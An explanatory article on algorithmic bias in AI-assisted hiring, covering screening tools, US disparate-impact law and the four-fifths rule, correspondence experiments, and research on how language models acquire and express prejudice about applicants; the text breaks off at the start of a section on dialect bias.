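# Algorithmic bias in AI-assisted hiring and in overall judgements about people

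## What is AI-assisted hiring, and what counts as bias in it?

AI-assisted hiring means using software for part of the work of choosing employees, such as placing job advertisements, searching for candidates, sorting résumés or scoring interviews. Some of this software follows rules that a person wrote. Much of the rest derives its rules from data, such as records of past hires. Employers also use language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and answer requests in words. A recruiter can ask one to assess an applicant, much as they would ask a colleague.

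Algorithmic bias in hiring means that software systematically treats applicants of different races, sexes, ages or other groups differently when their qualifications do not explain the difference. Human employers discriminated long before this software existed, and experiments on them provide the baseline for judging it. Much of the research and many of the legal terms come from the United States.

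### One application, from advertisement to offer

When a woman looks for work as a payroll clerk, software affects her chances before she applies anywhere, because employers advertise through social networks and job sites whose systems select who sees each advertisement. If the system never shows her a vacancy, she does not learn that it existed, and nobody has a record of rejecting her. The next stage is matching, in which job sites compare users' profiles with vacancies, then suggest vacancies to her and suggest her to recruiters.

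Once she applies, a program usually splits her résumé into fields for employers, dates, degrees and skills. Screening software then rejects, scores or ranks the application. When a post attracts hundreds of applicants, the recruiter may open only the top of the list, so a low rank can amount to a rejection that no person made. If she gets through, software may schedule her interview. It may also conduct it, recording her answers on video, transcribing them and producing a score. At the offer stage, it may suggest a salary. Many people who work in hiring would rather handle the last steps themselves. One respondent to a survey by SHRM, the American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, wanted AI kept out of final candidate evaluations and salary negotiations.

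In that survey, which SHRM ran in December 2025 and published as *The State of AI in HR 2026*, 27% of HR professionals said their organisation used AI in recruiting, more than in any other area of HR, and 39% said it used AI somewhere in HR. The second figure was 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% among those with fewer than 100. The report gives the sample as 1,908 people in its body and 1,722 in its note on method, while SHRM's own summary, *The State of AI in HR in 2026* (House, 2026), gives "more than 1,900". The respondents came from SHRM's research panel and SHRM did not weight their answers, so the percentages describe the panel's workplaces and only roughly represent American employers at large. They probably understate how often applicants encounter such software, since the biggest employers use it most and also receive the most applications.

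Other surveys produce much higher numbers. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers and found that nearly 80% use AI, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. That figure may include managers who draft interview questions with a chatbot, even if their company hasn't adopted AI. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a news report's figure of 62% of companies for the United Kingdom.

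These totals don't separate judging people from office work. According to SHRM, the most common uses in recruiting are writing job postings, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews. Of these, only screening and matching rank applicants. Oversight also seems limited, since 56% of HR professionals told SHRM that they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

### Four kinds of tool

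A keyword filter is the simplest screening tool. Someone writes a list of terms, say "payroll" and "Excel", and the software rejects any résumé without them. It will reject an applicant who wrote "wages administration" instead of "payroll". But anyone can look at the list, see the mistake and object to it.

A model trained on past decisions learns from old applications supplied by the employer, each with a label recording what happened, such as "hired" or a manager's later performance rating. It finds the combination of details that best predicts the label, then scores new applicants the same way. Its score therefore estimates how earlier managers would have judged the applicant, which may differ from how well the applicant would do the job. If those managers judged women more harshly than equally good men, the labels contain their prejudice, a problem known as label bias. Deleting the applicant's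 sex from the data does not reliably solve this, because a women's college or a particular sport can act as a proxy, a detail that reveals group membership without naming it.

An embedding ranker converts the vacancy and each résumé into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the lists, usually by cosine similarity. To calculate this, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, suppose the vacancy is (3, 4), applicant A is (4, 3) and applicant B is (5, 0). All three have length 5. Applicant A scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and applicant B scores 15/25 = 0.60, so A ranks higher. Bone and colleagues used this calculation to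 measure how well the job titles, degrees and skills of invented candidates fitted a vacancy. The method's advantage is that "wages administration" and "payroll" get similar embeddings even though they share no words. Its drawback is that real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and a recruiter cannot tell what any one of them stands for.

Finally, an employer can send the vacancy and the résumé to a language model and ask for a score or a choice. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told models to act as an HR hiring manager and answer with one word, yes or no, on whether a candidate should go forward to a phone screen. Bone and colleagues presented two candidates for the same vacancy and asked which one to call, and as a check they also tried ratings from 1 to 10. The format affects what a researcher can detect, because even a faint preference can decide a forced choice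 between two candidates but may not show when a model can answer "yes" to both. Commercial products can combine these tools, for example by using a keyword filter, then an embedding ranker, then a language model to write summaries of the remaining candidates.

Developers build a language model in two phases, and bias can come from either. The first phase produces a base model, which has learned only to continue a text with likely next words. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. A base model can pick up patterns in what people have written about one another, and post-training can weaken those patterns, reverse them or add new ones. Employers normally use post-trained models. Bone and colleagues tested both versions of ten models to find out which phase a given bias came from.

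### Overall verdicts and questions with an answer

Employers can make very different requests of a language model about the same résumé. Suppose an employer asks the model about the payroll applicant, "Is she a good fit for our team? Answer yes or no." The employer is requesting a holistic judgement, which is one overall verdict on a person with no fixed rule for combining the evidence. The employer hasn't specified whether two years out of work should count against her, how much a degree is worth compared with experience, or what "fit" means. Gao and colleagues also requested a holistic judgement with their one-word prompt.

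Now suppose the employer asks, "Does she have at least two years of paid payroll work? Give the employers and dates." That is a verifiable criterion, a question about an applicant that a document or a test can settle. Two careful people with the same records should give the same answer, and if the answer is wrong, the applicant can point to the error. A résumé establishes only what the applicant claims, so the employer still needs a reference or a payslip to confirm it.

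Many employers use a rubric, which falls in between. It is a written list of criteria with a scale for scoring each. Its items can still require holistic judgement, even though a rubric looks objective. "Payroll experience: one point per year, up to five" can be checked, but "Communication skills: 0 to 5" leaves the judge nearly as free as "good fit" does. Somebody also has to decide how much each item counts towards the total.

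### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law, chiefly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, recognises two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of their group membership. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that appears neutral selects one group much less often. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes disparate treatment as intentional, whereas a practice with a disparate impact can be unlawful without proof of intent.

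*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes two 2019 cases brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. In one, the EEOC alleged disparate treatment after a retail chain's staff told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. In the other, it alleged that a trucking company caused a disparate impact on women by giving every applicant the same physical abilities test.

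Disparate treatment does not require hostility. Kline and colleagues point out that employers who avoid a group out of dislike and those who avoid it because of beliefs about its average productivity are typically both treating individuals differently based on a protected trait. This makes the concept easier to apply to a program, which has no feelings to investigate. If a program lowers a résumé's score when only the name changes, it treats the two applicants differently. Some employers try to prevent this through redaction, which means removing names, pronouns and other signs of identity before the application is judged. Disparate impact is still possible after redaction, because a neutral rule about career breaks or physical strength has the same effect on an anonymous application.

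Judging disparate impact requires deciding how large a difference in selection rates matters. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for this in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024).

Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants from one group advance to interview, and 42 of 100 from another. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

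0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

The ratio is below 0.80, so an agency applying the rule would see evidence of adverse impact. If 48 people from the less selected group had advanced, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. Agencies may disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers. If three of five applicants from one group advance and two of five from another, the ratio is 0.67, but one different decision would have closed the gap. Agencies may also act on a higher ratio if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. If 60,000 of 100,000 applicants advance from one group and 51,000 of 100,000 from another, the ratio of 0.85 is high enough to pass, but chance could not plausibly produce a difference that large. In the example of 60 and 42, a standard test gives a probability of about one in a hundred that chance alone would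 produce a gap that wide.

Under the guidelines, an employer may keep a procedure with a low ratio after validating it, for instance by showing with data that its scores predict job performance. If two procedures work about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

Under the guidelines, agencies also look at the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process, and will usually leave the separate steps alone if that result is acceptable. This matters for software because it often handles just one step. If each of three stages passes one group at 0.9 times the rate of the other, every stage meets the four-fifths threshold, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and fails. A screening tool that favors one group can also escape notice if recruiters happen to compensate for it later.

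The rule's federal standing is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. In its view, unequal results should lead to liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The EEOC has moved to rescind the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is going to the White House for review. Before any final rule had been issued, Ogletree Deakins reported that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, advise employers to keep analysing adverse impact anyway. The impact ratio remains a useful calculation whatever happens to the guidelines, and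 New York City's audit law for hiring software relies on it.

### The human baseline

Researchers cannot tell from a low impact ratio alone what caused it. Real applicants differ in many ways, and an apparent racial gap might reflect something in their files that only the employer saw. To address this, some early studies sent trained pairs of actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was about.

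A correspondence experiment avoids both problems by using written applications. The researcher submits matched applications that differ only in a signal of identity, such as the name, and counts the replies. Because the researcher assigns the names at random, a reliable difference in replies must come from the name. The result is usually a callback gap, which is the percentage-point difference between the rates at which two groups are advanced to interview.

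The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then checked them with members of the public in Chicago and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were statistically distinctive but which many people did not perceive as Black. They typically sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and put a Black-sounding name on one of each pair.

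Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés for each callback, and those with Black-sounding names about 15. A white-sounding name raised callbacks as much as eight additional years of experience. Stronger résumés drew nearly 30% more callbacks than weaker ones when the name sounded white, but the improvement was smaller when it sounded Black. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that employers merely use race to fill in missing information, because more information about the applicant should then have narrowed the gap.

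Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, beginning in 2019. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers, normally eight to a job, in four pairs with one Black and one white name in each. Within 30 days employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for the applicants' other characteristics the gap was 2.1 points. (Gao and colleagues cite this study for a gap of 1.6 points within employers; 2.1 is its headline figure.)

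Firms varied widely around that average. The standard deviation of the gap across firms was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap itself, and the worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected no more than about one of them to be a false alarm. The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Software does not seem to explain the differences between firms, since gaps varied little across the outside companies whose systems run the firms' hiring websites. Firms that contacted applicants from a more centralised office had much smaller gaps.

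These experiments also show how much the choice of measure matters. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates imply an impact ratio of about 0.67, well below the four-fifths mark. The rates in the later study give 0.92, which passes easily, although the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It passes because a gap of two percentage points is small relative to a 25% contact rate, though the same gap would be large relative to a 5% rate. A hiring tool can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule and still treat people differently because of their names.

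Correspondence experiments have limits that also apply to any test built on them. They end at the first contact, so they provide no evidence about interviews, offers or pay. Kline and colleagues add that such a study can miss bias against applicants who are more or less qualified than the invented ones. Names might signal social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each first name with the education of mothers who chose it and found little relationship, so class is unlikely to explain most of the gap in callbacks, though it can't be ruled out. The result is also an average over many applications, so it cannot show why a particular person heard nothing.

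Researchers now run the same experiment on language models in place of employers. An employer would notice two identical résumés under different names, so field researchers have to vary the details and rely on large numbers to even them out. A model can judge the two versions in separate requests, so only the name needs to differ. Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 such pairs to each of 14 models and found that models released since 2024 show either no significant racial gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names, the opposite of the pattern among human employers. But because only the name varies, this kind of test can detect only disparate treatment prompted by the name. If a model marks down career breaks, and women have more of them, both résumés in every pair will lose the same number of points and the callback gap will be zero.

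## How does a model come to hold prejudices about people?

A test that changes only the name on a résumé can detect that a model treats two applicants differently, but it can't identify the cause, which determines the fix. If the model copied an employer's old decisions, the employer needs better data, and if post-training added the prejudice, only the developer can remove it. Researchers have described four ways a model can become prejudiced: prejudiced labels, associations in text, post-training, and judging a group after too few tries. Controlled experiments support the last two. For labels and text, researchers understand the mechanism well but mostly infer its role in any particular hiring tool.

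### Labels from past decisions

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to review résumés and pick out the best applicants. Dastin (2018) described the project in a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on anonymous interviews with five people familiar with it. The team trained its software on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The team built 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The software scored applicants from one to five stars.

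By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical staff were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills most applicants shared, such as writing code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

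Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but the models could still have used other proxies. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

The common explanation that most of the résumés came from men is not enough on its own. Suppose 1,000 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires one in ten of each. The word "women's" then carries no information about who was hired, so penalising it would not help a model predict hiring. If the company hires 100 of the men but only five of the women, the word goes with half the chance of being hired, and a model trained to predict hiring will mark it down. Alternatively, a model that scores résumés by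 their resemblance to earlier ones would penalise "women's" simply because it is rare. Dastin does not say which outcome Amazon's models learned to predict, so label bias is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

Training rewards a model for reproducing its labels, including the prejudiced ones. The choice of label can therefore make the model more or less prejudiced. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes two common practices. Some vendors train a model to predict whether a recruiter would interview the applicant. Others train it to predict who gets hired, but count everyone the recruiters turned away as a failure. Both practices treat the recruiter's decision as a fact about the applicant, and the paper cites earlier work showing that models built this way tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

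### Associations in text

A model can acquire prejudices without being trained on any hiring decisions. Programs that build embeddings give similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. If writers mention engineers mostly in sentences about men, the list for "engineer" ends up closer to the list for "he" than to the one for "she".

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the best-known measure of this in 2017, the word-embedding association test. They modelled it on a psychological test that infers people's associations from their reaction times. As *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains, the researcher picks two sets of target words, say technical jobs and caring jobs, and two sets of attribute words, say male and female words. The association of a target word w with attribute set A as compared with set B is:

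s(w, A, B) = average cosine similarity of w to the words in A − average cosine similarity of w to the words in B

If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.45 to the male words and 0.25 to the female words, its score is 0.20. If "nurse" has averages of 0.25 and 0.55, its score is −0.30. The researcher adds up the scores of the technical jobs and subtracts the total for the caring jobs. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researcher shuffles the job words between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original.

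The test reproduced many associations already known from people. Some were harmless, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, but others were harmful. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) confirmed one of the harmful ones with a larger vocabulary of emotional words: European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. The same study found no clear difference in sentiment between male and female names. Caliskan and colleagues concluded that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases" (quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, 2019).

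The embeddings in those experiments gave each word one fixed list of numbers. Language models recompute each word's numbers according to the text around it, but they too learn from which words occur together.

An association affects a judgement most directly in an embedding ranker. If a vacancy has the embedding (3, 4) and an applicant has the embedding (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 0.96. If a line about a women's chess club changes the applicant's embedding to (4, 2), the similarity falls to 0.89 and she drops in the ranking, although her fitness for the job has not changed. Associations affect a language model's judgement less directly. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and when it is asked for a "yes" or "no", a name that often appeared near praise or doubt in the training text can change the relative probabilities of the two answers.

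There is experimental evidence that models pick up prejudice from text. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, a 2023 study, trained models further on tweets by American partisans and found that the models absorbed the biases in those tweets. Asking a model about its views may not reveal such associations. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still hold implicit biases. These findings don't show how much an association affects a hiring decision. If human writing fully explained models' prejudices, base models should strongly show those of human employers, but in hiring tests they mostly don't.

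### Post-training

In post-training, a developer shows the model examples of good answers or rewards the answers the developer prefers. Researchers can measure the effect by giving the model the same task before and after post-training.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested ten matched pairs of models. The researchers generated applicants for 177 American occupations from public labour-market data, so they knew each applicant's exact skills, education and experience. Each résumé stated the applicant's sex and race, and whether they reported a disability, rather than hinting at identity through a name. Each model chose between two differently qualified applicants 70,800 times, and the researchers used a regression to separate the influence of qualifications from that of stated identity.

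Their figures for the matched pairs imply that base models chose women about 3% more often than equally qualified men, and post-trained models about 13% more often. The advantage for Black applicants over white ones grew from about 2% to 10%, and the penalty for a disability grew from about 3% to 8%. Because the two models in a pair start from the same base model, or in one case a closely related one, this is causal evidence that post-training enlarged the effects, though it does not identify which part of post-training was responsible. Bone and colleagues compared their own pairs and also found that post-training shifted choices towards women and Black candidates, and away from candidates over 40.

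A less alarming explanation for part of this growth is that base models are poor at the task. Their choices barely depended on qualifications, so a weak effect in a base model may partly mean that the model was choosing almost at random. Post-training multiplied the weight of every qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5, the advantages for female and Black applicants by about five, and the disability penalty by 2.5. Relative to qualifications, the advantages grew only modestly and the disability penalty shrank. In absolute terms, however, a disabled applicant is worse off under the post-trained model.

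Wang and colleagues also compared résumés with and without work experience. Those without it lacked most of the evidence about the applicant's skills, and on these résumés post-training introduced an extra penalty for women, Black applicants and disabled applicants. This resembles what economists call statistical discrimination, in which an employer who lacks information about a person relies on a belief about their group.

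To find out why post-training helped two groups and hurt another, Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety examples used to post-train Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, nearly as often as race (5.1%) and gender (5.8%). But examples that argued for the group's equality were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. That shortage could explain the penalty for disability, but this is an inference, because nobody has retrained the model with more such examples about disability to see whether the penalty disappears.

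Other work gives the original training text a larger role. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and swapped the data sets used to teach them to follow instructions. They trained each of the four combinations three times, then scored each model on 32 cognitive biases. The scores grouped more closely by base model than by instruction data. On a measure of how cleanly the groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. The pattern was the same in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that outside developers had trained.

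The two findings are compatible because Itzhak and colleagues tested whether the choice of instruction data matters, while Wang and colleagues tested whether post-training matters at all. T5 showed almost no tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is until its developers trained it on instructions, after which it showed a strong one. So a base model can hold a disposition that only becomes visible after such training. The separation of 0.10 is also weak in absolute terms. The models were small and are now old, and most of the 32 biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, have nothing to do with social groups.

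*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measured the expertise in models' output when the prompt mentioned a demographic group. Instruction training generally raised the level of expertise for all groups but left their order much the same. There were exceptions, such as one Gemma model that scored lower for white people after the training. Post-training can evidently leave a ranking inherited from pretraining largely unchanged in one task while strongly changing the outcome of another.

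### Too few tries

A model can also form a prejudice after training, if it makes repeated decisions and remembers how they turned out. Suppose an employer hires from groups A and B, and nine in ten people from each would succeed. The employer tries one person from each group, then always hires from the group with the better record. The chance that the first A succeeds and the first B fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. When that happens, B's record is zero out of one. A's record can never fall to zero, because it already includes a success, so the employer never hires another B. The reverse is equally likely, so there is an 18% chance that the employer permanently excludes one group because its first hire failed.

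An employer who overrates a group keeps hiring from it and eventually sees the mistake, but one who underrates a group stops hiring from it and gets no further evidence. The employer can't see the mistake in the overall results either, because nine in ten hires still succeed. Researchers call this a failure to balance exploration (trying options to learn about them) with exploitation (using what has worked so far). *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2021) proposed it as a source of stereotypes in people.

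#### The hiring game

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a game that psychologists had designed to test this idea. They presented the work, *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The player advises the mayor of an invented city on 40 hires. In each round, the player fills a job by choosing among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player learns at once whether the hire worked out, and earns a point if it did. The jobs fall into four classes, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, for instance, rank high on both and janitors low on both. The player isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

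To measure segregation, Wu and colleagues calculated how evenly each group's hires spread over the four classes of job, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the group's hires that went into each class. The entropy is 2 bits if the hires are spread evenly across the classes and 0 if they all went into one. The segregation score is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, so it runs from 0, when every group is spread evenly, to 2, when each group's hires all went into a single class. If every group's hires split equally between two classes, the score is 1.

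Random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 hires never come out perfectly even. People scored 0.84. The leading models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 1.83. Claude Sonnet 4, when it answered without reasoning first, scored 1.79, more than eight times the score of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Across model families, newer and larger models segregated more, although they did better on a standard bias test made up of isolated questions.

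This is good causal evidence that the models formed the prejudice during the game. Chance alone determined which hires succeeded, and different groups ended up in different jobs from one run to the next. When Wu and colleagues asked the models for only a first hire, before any feedback, they found almost no link between groups and jobs. They then replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used jobs that people stereotypically associate with each. The two models they tested segregated the groups about as strongly as before, but the same groups tended to end up in the same jobs across runs, which suggests that the models had learned these associations from text.

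Adding "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the instructions sometimes reduced segregation, but much less than a diversity bonus did. Under the bonus, each hire earned an extra 1/(1 + n) points, where n was the number of people from that group already hired in that class of job. Every model except Gemini then segregated less than random hiring would, and less than people offered the same bonus. The models responded to the reward, but this doesn't show that they had learned to judge the groups correctly. Wu and colleagues also found that the bonus lowers the success rate if the groups do suit different jobs.

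More information about individuals also reduced segregation. In a version about settling refugees in Canadian cities, adding age and education cut the average segregation score by 0.70. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape, which have little to do with settling in a city, cut it by 0.42.

The game is very different from ordinary recruitment. In the main version, the player knows nothing about applicants except their group, and loses no points by segregating them, because everyone is equally likely to succeed. A real employer may wait a year to find out whether a hire was good. A model that reads each résumé in a separate request has no record of earlier hires to generalise from, so only systems that keep a memory of outcomes can develop prejudices this way. Wu and colleagues also tried groups with different success rates, and the models named the best group for a job only 26% of the time,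 about what guessing would achieve. That result is weaker than it sounds, because forty hires spread over sixteen combinations of group and job class leave two or three observations for each, too few for anyone to tell a 90% success rate from an 85% one.

#### Groups of AI agents

Similar patterns can develop when models judge each other. In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, Guo and Xu (2026) simulated a workplace of identical AI agents known only by number. The agents received random tasks, succeeded 80% of the time whatever the task, talked among themselves and then assessed who suited which job. Within each run, they came to firmly associate particular agents with particular jobs, but these associations averaged out to almost nothing across all runs. When another agent assigned the tasks as boss, an index of role stereotyping rose from about 0.7 to 0.9.

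These agents belonged to no groups, so the experiment is more about undeserved individual reputations than prejudice in the usual sense. Guo and Xu also relied partly on a language model to judge whether stereotypes had formed, and it flagged them in nearly every run, with or without a boss. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) studied simulated learners, AI agents and people who made hiring decisions alone or together. They found that sharing information can create bias even when everyone uses it rationally, so pooling limited experience does not reliably prevent bias.

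#### Exploration with a firm's real applicants

Li and colleagues tested the value of exploration on 88,666 applications to a large American company, made between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about one in ten of those. Li and colleagues compared its recruiters' choices with those of two models. Both learned from the 2016 and 2017 interviews to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and both kept updating as they worked through later applications. One simply chose the applicants with the highest predictions. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

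score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and another has 0.25 with an uncertainty of 0.06. The first model uses only the predicted chance, so it ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring model adds twice the uncertainty, which gives scores of 0.34 and 0.37, so it ranks the second applicant higher. Uncertainty is greatest for applicants whose race, education or work history is unusual in the training data.

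| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model without exploration | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

Both models appear to choose better than the recruiters did, but the one without exploration more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The exploring model more than doubled that share, though its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the other model's. When Li and colleagues withheld race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model, it still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

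The hiring rates are estimates because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues inferred their outcomes from those of similar applicants whom the company did interview. As a check, they used the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were more lenient than others. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only if a lenient recruiter reviewed their application, those whom the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This suggests that the recruiters had been passing over good applicants from these groups.

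The company never used either model, so the study is a reconstruction. It also counts applicants as good if the company decided to hire them, and those decisions may be prejudiced. The bonus shrinks as the model gathers data, so any lasting change in who gets interviewed would depend on how the newly interviewed applicants performed. Li and colleagues found no report of a firm using such a model, and believed that most commercial hiring software learns only from applicants employers have already chosen.

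## Why are overall verdicts about people open to prejudice?

A model can associate a group with a trait without that association affecting every answer it gives. Suppose a nurse's résumé lists a licence and its expiry date. A model that reads the résumé correctly will correctly answer whether her licence is current, whatever it has learned about women or nurses. If the employer asks instead whether she would be a good fit for the ward, the résumé doesn't contain the answer, but the model has to give one anyway. According to the ambiguity argument, when the evidence and the instructions leave a question open, something else must settle it, and learned associations can do so.

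Some arithmetic illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a judge's probability of saying yes to an applicant is:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e + b)))

Here e is the strength of the evidence, which is zero when the points for and against the applicant balance, and b is the judge's lean towards or against the applicant's group. If b is 0 for group A and −0.5 for group B, two strong applicants with e = 4, one from each group, have chances of 98.2% and 97.1%, a gap of about one percentage point. The same prejudice gives two borderline applicants with e = 0 chances of 50% and 37.8%, a gap of about 12 points.

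Applicants can end up near the borderline because their files are thin or mixed. This can also happen with a full file when the employer has asked for a holistic judgement, because the judge can then decide how to weigh its contents after seeing the applicant. The argument does not predict which group will lose, since b can be positive for a group that employers used to reject.

### Evidence from people

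In *Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions*, Dovidio and Gaertner (2000) asked white American students to assess a Black or a white candidate for a peer-counselling job. The candidate's qualifications were clearly strong, clearly weak or ambiguous. The students discriminated against the Black candidate when the qualifications were ambiguous, but not when they were clearly strong or weak. Dovidio and Gaertner collected the data in 1988–89 and again ten years later. Self-reported prejudice had fallen by then, but the pattern in the decisions remained.

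Their explanation is that people who sincerely reject prejudice avoid discriminating where it would be obvious, but discriminate where they can attribute the decision to something else. This explanation assumes a wish to appear fair, which a model may not have, but the arithmetic above produces the same pattern without that wish.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment, the racial gap in callbacks was wider for stronger résumés, which seems to contradict this. But employers didn't respond to most of the stronger résumés either, so few of those applicants can have looked like clear choices. When most applicants fail, better evidence moves them towards the borderline. In the formula, raising e from −3 to −2 widens the gap from 1.8 points to 4.3. This explains a wider gap in points, but not why a better résumé helped applicants with Black-sounding names proportionally less.

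The other source of openness to prejudice is an undefined criterion, such as fit with the organisation. In research on elite professional firms published in 2012, the sociologist Lauren Rivera found that recruiters favoured candidates who shared their leisure activities, cultural references and style of presenting themselves, which she called "cultural matching". According to the summary in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026), what recruiters reported as fit with the organisation was really similarity to the interviewer. An applicant who grew up skiing has an advantage with an interviewer who skis, although skiing is irrelevant to the job, and such pastimes depend on class and race. Rivera's study was not an experiment, so it does not estimate how many people lost a job this way.

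Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the recruitment company Recruit, tested similar language on six small models. They wrote 20 pairs of job adverts with the same job title. One advert in each pair used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", and the other used the language of equal opportunity. The models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to candidates whose profiles were identical apart from their stated race. The "fit" wording lowered the scores of non-White candidates, and the effect was large. However, the equal-opportunity adverts explicitly welcomed under-represented applicants, so part of the difference may come from that welcome rather than from the "fit" wording. The study also varied what the adverts said, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of what an employer asks.

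### Dialect

The strongest evidence that models use irrelevant details to settle open questions comes from research on dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. It paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, with translations into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. The paper also ran the tests on unmatched tweets, since people who write differently usually write about different things too.

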